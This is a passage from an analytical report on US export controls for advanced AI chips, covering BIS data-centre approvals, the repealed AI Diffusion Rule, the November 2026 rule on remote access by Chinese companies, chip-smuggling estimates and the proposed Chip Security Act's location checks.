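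Applying is voluntary, and a company that BIS turns down can still receive chips under ordinary licences, so an operator with something to hide has little reason to apply. BIS expected ten applications. Its official paperwork estimate used the existing average of 29.4 minutes per application, which is too little time to prepare a cybersecurity plan.

### What follows approval

If the committee agrees, BIS sends a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions, which vary with the risk. Examples in the Federal Register include barring anyone who works for a company on the Entity List, admitting US inspectors, and refusing to supply computing power above set limits to countries of concern. The last condition would have let BIS restrict remote customers at an approved site two years before its general rule on such customers.

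The operator reports to BIS by 15 July for the first half of the year and by 15 January for the second. Each report covers the stock of chips, when they arrived and who received them, how the operator is using its computing power, and its current customers and what they use. Between reports, the operator must promptly tell BIS about any material change to the information in its application. BIS can review the records on site.

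Foreign companies that re-export chips to the site file their own reports on the same dates, with quantities and values. For goods sent directly from the United States, BIS has shipping records. BIS can therefore check the operator's reports against a second record of the same deliveries. If the suppliers report 100 racks and the operator reports 98, someone has to explain the difference. This could reveal a shipment that disappeared before the operator entered it in the inventory.

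BIS can suspend or revoke an approval, and it has revoked some under the older programme. In 2025, its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* withdrew approvals in China, where the approved sites had included memory-chip plants belonging to Samsung and SK hynix.

An operator's obligations also end if the chips stop needing a licence for their destination, even without a revocation. If G42 had held a VEU approval in July 2026, when BIS let it receive chips without a licence, the approval's conditions would probably have lapsed. BIS could still have reviewed the records of earlier shipments.

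### The January 2025 version

The Biden administration expanded the scheme in its last days, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The expanded version offered "universal" and "national" approvals. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, a universal approval would let a company from the United States or certain allied countries build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. A national approval would cover one country at a time. Companies such as G42, from outside the United States and those allied countries, could get only national approval, and only if their government had an arrangement with the United States.

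| | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS approves | Specific sites | A company, worldwide or in one country |
| Security | The applicant describes its plans | The applicant meets fixed US standards and gets a yearly outside assessment |
| Chip reports | Stock and deliveries at the site | Accounts for the whole corporate group, including losses and resales |
| Computing power | No general cap | Percentage caps for universal approvals |

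The detailed terms are in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. A company with universal approval could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the close allies, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies could place no more than 50% outside the United States. BIS measured computing power by adding up the TPP of all the advanced chips the company and its affiliates owned:

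TPP in the country ÷ TPP worldwide ≤ 0.07

The UAE was not among the close allies. Stargate UAE would hold about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, so a single American company that wanted to own all of them would have needed a worldwide fleet of at least

1.25 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ 18 million H100-equivalents

For the full 5 GW campus it would have needed about 89 million.

These caps are harder to check than a simple limit on the number of chips. An inspector in Abu Dhabi can count the chips there but cannot work out a percentage without knowing how many the company owns elsewhere. The cap also applied only to chips the company owned, so an American firm could have rented chips from G42 without using up its 7%.

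Operators would have sent BIS a full site-by-site account of their chips and total computing power every 1 February and 1 August. They would also have had to report chips they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. This would have made false repair records riskier, because BIS could have compared the reported losses with the site's usual failure rate.

The security terms were much more specific than in 2024. The operator had to meet the standards the US government sets for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, plus nine further controls from the NIST catalogue. An accredited assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The core server areas could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces needed an escort to enter.

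Some terms protected AI models rather than chips. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Operators had to apply extra restrictions to any connection fast enough to copy the weights of the most advanced closed models within six months. For a model with a trillion weights of one byte each, that speed is

10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

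which is far slower than a home internet connection, so the restrictions would have applied to almost any useful link.

Operators also needed permission to train such models outside the close allies, though they could use them there to answer customers' requests. To enforce this, BIS would have had to know whether the chips were training models or answering requests.

### Withdrawal and rescission

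None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The baseline security obligations were not due to start until 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

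GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision Senator Warren requested from Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect after the announcement. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take.

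The position was particularly awkward for a data centre that wanted VEU approval, because it could not easily know which standards the committee would apply. Officials can decline to enforce a ban by leaving violators alone, but the VEU terms were conditions for getting permission, and BIS had disowned the version in the rulebook without publishing another. The January 2025 terms were still in the regulations in August 2026.

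BIS planned to repeal the rule by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, another law firm. BIS repealed it on 19 November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals mainly with rented computing power.

The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule ended the caps and the universal category, but it is less certain whether the original VEU scheme survived. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the repeal as covering "most of" the rule, and lists a licence exception for chip manufacturing among the parts that BIS kept. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, says that BIS removed the whole data-centre framework from the VEU regulations, but elsewhere in the article, an investment newsletter, he describes BIS as removing only the "cap structure". If he is right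 about the framework, BIS no longer approves sites in advance, but if BIS removed only what it had added in January 2025, a data centre could still apply on the 2024 terms.

It is also unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre. It must publish a list of approved users, but the list it printed when the scheme began contained only the older approvals in China and India. The scheme then ran on its original terms for 15 weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule replaced them, which left little time to review a site and negotiate with the host government. When the Commerce Department cleared chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025, it approved a fixed quantity for each company instead of a site. This suggests that BIS approved few data centres or none, but the evidence is not conclusive.

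### The tiered plan of March 2026

A plan that leaked in March 2026 would have set the terms by the number of chips. It reportedly had one band for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a middle band, and a top band for 200,000 or more. In the top band the host government would have had to give assurances and might have had to accept inspections.

At 2 kW per chip, the lowest band ended at 2 MW, a fifth of the size at which BIS asks exporters to look more closely. The top band began at 400 MW, twice the capacity of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. G42's first 35,000 chips, at 70 MW, would have fallen between these bands.

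Bands like these concentrate officials' time on the largest sites, but they also give buyers a reason to split their orders. Someone who wanted 5,000 chips could place five orders of 1,000 through different companies, unless BIS traced the owners and added the orders together. BIS would also have had to decide how to treat a site that grew from one band into another over several years.

The bands do not appear in BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule. The licence requirements it describes depend on the destination, where the buyer has its headquarters, and how much computing power the data centre supplies to companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it could still add similar bands.

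### Objections from host countries and industry

Morrison Foerster reports that industry and US partners and allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the administration dropped it. Gayed argues most strongly against the caps, writing that they subjected more than 120 countries to rationing and drove allied governments to negotiate with non-American suppliers. The CSIS researchers heard a similar warning about Huawei in the UAE.

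That is a good argument against rationing but a weaker one against vetting. BIS could inspect a data centre in Malaysia without limiting how many chips Malaysia may have, as it proposed to do in 2024. Vetting delays the first shipment, but a large site should make up that time on later ones.

Host governments have other reasons to dislike the terms. They have to negotiate assurances with Washington and accept visits by American officials to private buildings on their territory. Under the January 2025 version, if either government ended the arrangement, BIS could withdraw a company's national approval even if it had done nothing wrong. Companies from the Gulf also had to seek approval country by country, while those from close allies could get it for most of the world.

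Operators will probably find the demand for customer names the most sensitive requirement. A cloud provider that lists its potential customers reveals its sales plans, and some customers will not want a foreign government to know what they are working on. Security costs also weigh more heavily on small operators. Guards, assessors and compliance staff add little to the cost of a $30 billion campus, but a small data centre with 200 tenants has to write many of the same plans with far less revenue to pay for them. Any provider could also lose customers to competitors that don't apply, and G42 has made a similar complaint.

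### How much BIS would learn

Advance approval gives inspectors a clearer right of entry than they have for an ordinary end-use check. A VEU operator has agreed in writing to on-site reviews and could lose its approval for refusing one. But the 2024 rule does not mention unannounced visits, and an operator with two weeks' notice has time to tidy its records or borrow equipment to replace what is missing.

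Physically inspecting a random sample of 300 chips twice a year at each of ten sites would take one person about 1,000 hours, well under a working year. Even BIS's small staff abroad could manage that, although travel and tracing missing chips would add to the hours.

The reports are slower to reveal a problem. If a rack leaves a site on 1 January, the first report that should show the loss is due on 15 July, 195 days later. In that time, Stargate UAE could have received more than 3,500 other racks.

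Remote customers are even easier to miss. If the Chinese subsidiary in the earlier example started its three-month rental in January, it would be gone by April. The July report only has to list "current" customers, so an honest operator might leave it out. BIS could fix this by asking for the billing records of everyone who rented chips during the reporting period.

Even a complete list would depend on what the operator reported. BIS can check an operator's chip count against its suppliers' records, but it has no second source for checking who rents the chips. If the operator describes a tenant as a Singaporean software firm, BIS has to investigate the firm's owners itself. The yearly assessment in the 2025 version would have helped only a little, because the assessors were to test security controls, and a shell company can rent chips from a secure data centre.

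BIS would also need people who could judge whether the reported use made sense. Ten sites would send only 20 reports a year, but each report might describe hundreds of tenants. An official would have to notice, for example, that a tenant supposedly running a customer-service chatbot was using thousands of chips at full load day and night. Spotting this takes knowledge of AI workloads, which is a different skill from searching shipping records.

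BIS has the most influence over an operator that still needs chips. During a five-year construction programme, revoking approval would put most of the planned computing power at risk. Once the halls are full, revocation blocks spare parts and replacements but leaves the installed chips running. BIS would therefore do best to insist on access to customer records while the operator is still waiting for most of its racks.

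## A US rule on computing power rented to Chinese companies

For most of the time since October 2022, a Chinese company could use advanced American chips without importing any. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore could lawfully buy the chips and rent them to the Chinese company over a network. The company uploaded its data and code, ran the job and downloaded the result, such as a trained model.

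In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS narrowed its position on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it.

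### Megaspeed and Alibaba

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Reuters examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The approvals covered US$13.3 billion (S$16.7 billion) of contracts for Nvidia hardware that the US restricts for export to China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

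Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Another is an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centres outside China, and both work out at the same price:

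$2.12 billion ÷ 615 ≈ $3.45 million per system

$1.52 billion ÷ 440 ≈ $3.45 million per system

A server with eight chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so these systems were probably full racks of 72. If so, the 440 systems would hold about 31,700 chips, nearly as many as the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025.

Reuters found nothing in the records that identified who used the computing power or showed that any Chinese company had logged in. It also found no evidence that hardware had reached China.

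In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Republican senator Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion" of American chips to China through shell companies. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had checked and found no sign of diversion, and that Megaspeed's owner was outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China get $2 billion worth*. Former US officials told the New York Times that Megaspeed's links to China should have ruled out the sales anyway.

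On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by the EAR now needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) points out that the listing is a trade restriction, not a criminal conviction. BIS cited a risk that the companies would divert equipment, and it can list a company for such a risk without proving diversion. Liang's *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied diverting any chips.

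The contracts are well documented, but how anyone used the chips is not. Nvidia's answer also shows the limits of screening the buyer. Nvidia had looked at who owned Megaspeed, which bought the hardware, but the Chinese connection in the contracts was Megaspeed's customer.

### iFlytek

iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, could not freely buy American chips after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019. It worked around this by renting access to Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, from cloud providers and through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The scale of the renting is not on record. Under the 2009 opinion, renting was not in itself an export, but anyone who had shipped the chips for iFlytek's use might still have broken the rules.

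### What needs a licence

The new section 744.24 of the EAR puts the licence requirement on the hardware rather than on renting it out, which BIS still does not treat as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows or has reason to know that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP.

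The requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including those in Abu Dhabi. BIS will review applications case by case, so an operator can still serve a large Chinese customer if BIS approves.

The EAR normally do not apply to foreign products that contain only small amounts of American content. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS allows no such exception here, so the chips remain subject to the rule even when they are built into a foreign-made server.

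### How small the threshold is

With the H100's TPP of about 15,800, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The number is much lower for newer chips. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. (On 8-bit or 16-bit numbers the result is a third lower, but exporters use the highest.) The threshold is then

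12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

which is less than three racks.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Equipment | IT power | Share of a 500,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 servers of 8 | 1 MW | 0.15% |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 racks of 72 | 0.5 MW | 0.06% |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 racks of 72 | 0.4 MW | 0.04% |

A site with 500,000 GB300s has about 6,900 racks, and the operator needs a licence to rent three of them to a Chinese company. Nobody could detect a rental that small from the site's power draw. It is also far below BIS's 10 MW mark for closer scrutiny, since a 10 MW hall supplies 10 to 25 times the new threshold, depending on the chip. If the 440 systems Apex ordered were GB200 racks, they would exceed the threshold about 100 times over.

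BIS says it chose a level of computing power that companies can use to train or run advanced models. If 760 H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed for three months, they would perform

760 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a little over a tenth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and in a year it would be nearly half. TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do, so a customer could stay just under the threshold and still train a substantial model by taking longer. A higher threshold would have been easier for operators to monitor but would have let through more of the training that BIS wants to prevent.

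### Adding up the chips

A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting a little computing power at each of several sites. BIS therefore adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, a provider might rent 100 GB300s to the same Chinese company in each of three cities. Each site would supply only 6 million TPP, but if the sites are linked, the provider needs a licence because together they supply 18 million.

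Cloud providers commonly connect their data centres to let customers move work between them, so a provider's many small sites could count as one. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This could reduce the total that counts towards the threshold, and would make the Chinese customers' use easier to inspect.

BIS's introduction to the rule leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together, because it refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 150 GB300s each would each be under the limit, but together they would have 90 million TPP. A cautious operator will add up all its Chinese customers' computing power, at least until BIS explains how it reads the rule.

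The operator also has to group tenants by their owners. One Singapore company might rent two GB300 racks, with 8.6 million TPP, and another might rent one, with 4.3 million. If both belong to the same Chinese parent, the total is 13 million and the operator needs a licence.

### Finding the ultimate parent

The test depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on who works there. A Singaporean company with a Chinese parent therefore counts, but an American company with Chinese engineers does not.

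Apex's Chinese ownership would be easy to establish, since Alibaba acknowledges it as a subsidiary. Ownership is harder to trace when a tenant belongs to a holding company in a third country whose shareholders are not public. BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by Chinese parties.

The rule also covers indirect access. If a data centre operator rents 1,000 chips to a reseller in Thailand, and the reseller passes on 300 of them to a Chinese company, the operator is indirectly supplying that company. The reseller may have no Chinese owner, so the operator has to ask about the reseller's customers too.

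### When customers change after delivery

The EAR define a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS uses this definition to cover chips that have already been installed. If a data centre has no large Chinese customers when its chips arrive but wants to supply one years later, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must first get a licence. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original export, such as an investor that later bought the data centre.

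Operators already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If BIS takes 62 days to decide, its average in 2025, an operator would have to apply by about 17 December 2026, a month before comments on the rule are due.

BIS says an operator who misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". Like losing a site's advance approval, this would hurt a company still waiting for chips much more than one that has already filled its data halls.

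### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the posts a social media user sees. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption covers many ordinary uses, because Chinese retailers and social media companies run such systems for customers around the world.

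A Chinese company could claim to be running a recommender system while training a language model, since the same racks can do both. Alibaba has an online retail business and its own language models, so an operator could not tell from its line of business which work it was doing. The operator could ask the tenant for a written description of the work, but would need some technical record of what the chips computed to check it.

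A tenant might also use 1,000 chips for recommendations during the day and 300 of them for training at night. The operator would then need to know how the use changed from hour to hour, not just what the tenant declared when it signed the contract.

### Licences for five more countries

The other main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

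Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the supplier files reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia this way, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for BIS to grant a licence.

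The exclusion does not apply to the restriction on Chinese customers. If Microsoft rented three GB300 racks in Malaysia to a Chinese company for training models, it would face the same licence requirement as the Malaysian firm.

### What an operator has to record

To show that it followed the rule, an operator needs to know who each tenant is, who ultimately owns the tenant, and how many chips the tenant used at any time. Billing records contain much of this information, but cloud providers may never have linked them to company ownership or converted chip usage to TPP.

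Monthly averages would be misleading. A tenant that rents 800 GB300s for one week in a 30-day month averages 187, below the threshold of 200, although its peak is four times the threshold. Operators should therefore keep the hourly or daily figures.

| Record | What BIS could compare it with | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's headquarters and ultimate parent | Company registers, accounts, source of payments | A nominee owner hides the Chinese parent |
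| Chips each tenant used, by type and hour | Bills, and the chip supplier's delivery records | The operator leaves a tenant out of its billing system |
| Resellers and their customers | The resellers' own contracts | A reseller in another country refuses to cooperate |
| Purpose, if the tenant claims the recommender exemption | The tenant's business, and technical logs | The tenant also trains other models on the chips |
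| Connections between sites | Network plans and contracts | The operator describes linked sites as separate |

Payments may be the most revealing evidence. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to earlier Reuters reporting. Journalists also traced the connection from outside, through units in Singapore and Malaysia (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). Megaspeed's 2024 financial statements listed seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. BIS could do this kind of search for any large operator that files accounts, without visiting the site.

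It would not work as well for a small tenant. Three racks at $3.45 million each cost about $10 million, and renting them for a few months costs much less. The rent would not stand out in the accounts of a company with billions of dollars in contracts.

### Earlier plans for customer checks

Governments have tried to apply know-your-customer (KYC) checks, long required of banks, to cloud computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The plan was aimed at American cloud companies, so it would not have covered a Singaporean company that rented out its own chips.

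The AI Diffusion Rule also took limited steps to restrict cloud access, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank.

BIS included KYC requirements in its January 2026 terms for selling the H200 to China (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The company that receives the chips must have "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The applicant must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is located in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela. A qualified outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, though the test only confirms what the chips can do.

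The H200 terms give BIS more information about remote users than the November rule does. BIS receives their names before the chips leave, with no exception for rentals under 12 million TPP. Under the November rule, an operator that believes it is below the threshold has no reason to apply for a licence, so BIS may never see its customer list. Both the operator and BIS could then miss a mistake about who owns a tenant.

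KYC is most useful against a customer that hides its identity. It would have added little in Megaspeed's case, since Megaspeed presumably knew that Apex belonged to Alibaba. The problem was the lack of a clear duty to ask BIS before supplying the computing power. The November rule creates that duty, but KYC is still needed to find customers who are less open about their owners.

### Were earlier rentals already illegal?

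In the new rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of existing data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". Wiley concludes from the opinions of 2009 and 2014 that, before November 2026, US export controls did not prohibit data centres from giving remote access to users in countries that could not receive the chips.

The argument against the operators starts from a separate requirement, dating from November 2023, for a licence to supply chips to companies with a Chinese parent. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that many companies became unsure about this requirement after BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance that the requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries. If a cloud company bought chips because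 such a subsidiary had ordered and paid for them in advance, BIS could argue that the chips were really for the subsidiary, even though they stayed in the cloud company's building.

Much probably depends on the contract. A provider that bought chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese firm has a good defense in the old opinions, but one that ordered 440 racks with a Chinese company's money, for that company's sole use, has a weaker one. The 90-day period helps operators somewhat, because it would be strange for BIS to give them three months to get a license for a service that had been plainly illegal.

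The answer matters for the chips already in place, because if someone exported them illegally, General Prohibition 10 could bar other companies from financing or repairing them. Under the May guidance, however, genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice from BIS".

### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

BIS's legal authority over cloud services is uncertain. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says existing controls "do not clearly reach" computing power that a company rents remotely. The bill it discusses would give BIS explicit authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An earlier version had stalled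 in the Senate. The institute thinks the Senate's draft defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and wants the Senate to widen it.

The rule is easier to defend without the new law because BIS chose to regulate the chips instead of the service. It is likely to be hardest to defend for a chip that arrived years ago and has stayed with the same owner since. An operator could argue that taking on a new cloud customer doesn't change the chip's end user, because the operator still has the chip. BIS would reply that the end use has changed.

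BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS, which has about a dozen officers abroad, will still have to answer operators' questions about the rule and investigate violations.

Those officers also need help from host governments. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026, "We do not enforce America's export controls." He added that Singapore helps with American checks, investigates breaches of its own laws and does not want companies to use the country to get around US restrictions. Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats may secure cooperation but could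 also cause resentment.

A Chinese company could also evade the threshold by renting from several unrelated providers. If it rented 190 GB300s from each of ten providers, it would have 1,900 chips and 114 million TPP, but each provider would see only 11.4 million. This would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the connections between providers are slow. It would work much better for answering users' requests, since each copy of a model needs only a few chips and the copies can run separately. The rule is therefore likely to hamper large training runs more than everyday use of existing models.

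### Costs and reactions

The rule burdens operators in the five countries most. They need licences for their chips even if they have no Chinese customers, and a two-month wait could delay the opening of a new hall. American competitors can file reports instead, so some customers may move to them. BIS has some reason to favour American companies, because it has more legal power over them, but excluding local operators from the reporting option also protects those companies from local competition.

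Operators with Chinese customers could lose a great deal of business. Apex's advance payments of $4.2 billion give some idea of how much Chinese companies were prepared to spend. Smaller providers will also have to investigate who owns tenants that bring in little revenue, and some may decide it is cheaper to refuse every customer with a possible Chinese connection. That would reduce the risk of violations but also shut out companies the rule allows them to serve.

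The Carnegie Endowment found that industry groups and foreign governments were already wary of the Remote Access Security Act because it would give the US government broad authority over a service that crosses borders. The same objection applies to the November rule, which can require a Malaysian operator to ask the US government before accepting a customer in Malaysia.

Reports in November 2026 alleged that Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, was linked to the Chinese state and had helped to arrange chip smuggling. Reuters could not verify the reports, and China's government called them groundless and a smear. Alibaba has said it will "seek all legal avenues" against the listing of Apex, although US export law leaves courts little room to review such decisions.

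## Checking where the chips are

A data centre can give BIS an honest list of its customers even if smugglers took some of its chips before they were installed. In December 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are after export.

### How many chips smugglers take to China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total AI computing power and about half of what Stargate UAE would hold.

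The range is wide because nobody can count the shipments that investigators missed. Indictments and press reports point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly the bottom of the range, so the low estimate is right only if investigators and journalists have found almost everything. In an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared smuggling to an iceberg. He said it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. If the visible part is 300,000, the totals are

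300,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 600,000

300,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 3 million

The first figure is close to Epoch AI's median, and the second is nearly twice the top of its range. Tavenner also cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That estimate is in individual chips, whereas Epoch AI counts a newer chip as several H100s, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. In one case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over exporting and trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a New York Times report on a market vendor arranging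 a shipment to Shenzhen worth over $100 million.

Chinese buyers want these chips because the domestic ones are much weaker. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, quotes a former US official, Chris McGuire, who said the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best.

A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. It also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

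All of these routes divert chips without removing racks from a guarded campus. The greater risk at a very large site is that chips ordered in its name never arrive, or that a planned data centre exists mostly on paper and its owner sells the hardware. A location check would help detect both.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was taking place. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts the two statements.

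### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Act in May 2025. It covers the chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the control list. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, the Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the product.

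The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows mechanisms other than a tracker. It lists periodic audits at the buyer's site, location checks by timed network signals ("pings"), and certification by an American company that it still has all the chips under its own secure control. The Secretary could also accept other methods. Microsoft or OpenAI might therefore satisfy the Act in Abu Dhabi by signing a certificate, but G42 could do so only if it became an American company, which BIS expects to happen by April 2027.

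Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. An amendment that Huizenga filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would make the Commerce Department consult experts in security, privacy and export compliance, and report to Congress within 210 days of enactment.

The March text applies to "any" covered product sent to a foreign country, apparently including the chips that G42 can now receive without a licence. But if the Act became law at the end of 2026 and the Secretary used the full year, the UAE could import enough chips in the meantime to fill Stargate UAE. Those chips would not need a mechanism unless a company later moved them to a new owner or country.

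In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They still needed approval from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the bills' momentum to criticism of Huang and Nvidia from both parties.

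A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Senate released its own version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) notes that the two chambers still had to settle some points. The Act was therefore not yet law, and the tracking terms may have changed since March. McGuire told Reuters that negotiators had softened one of the other two chip bills. He also said that the package would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, which would give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis.

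### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Ping-based location verification rests on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A check works as follows:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip and records a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
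3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because nobody knew the number.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

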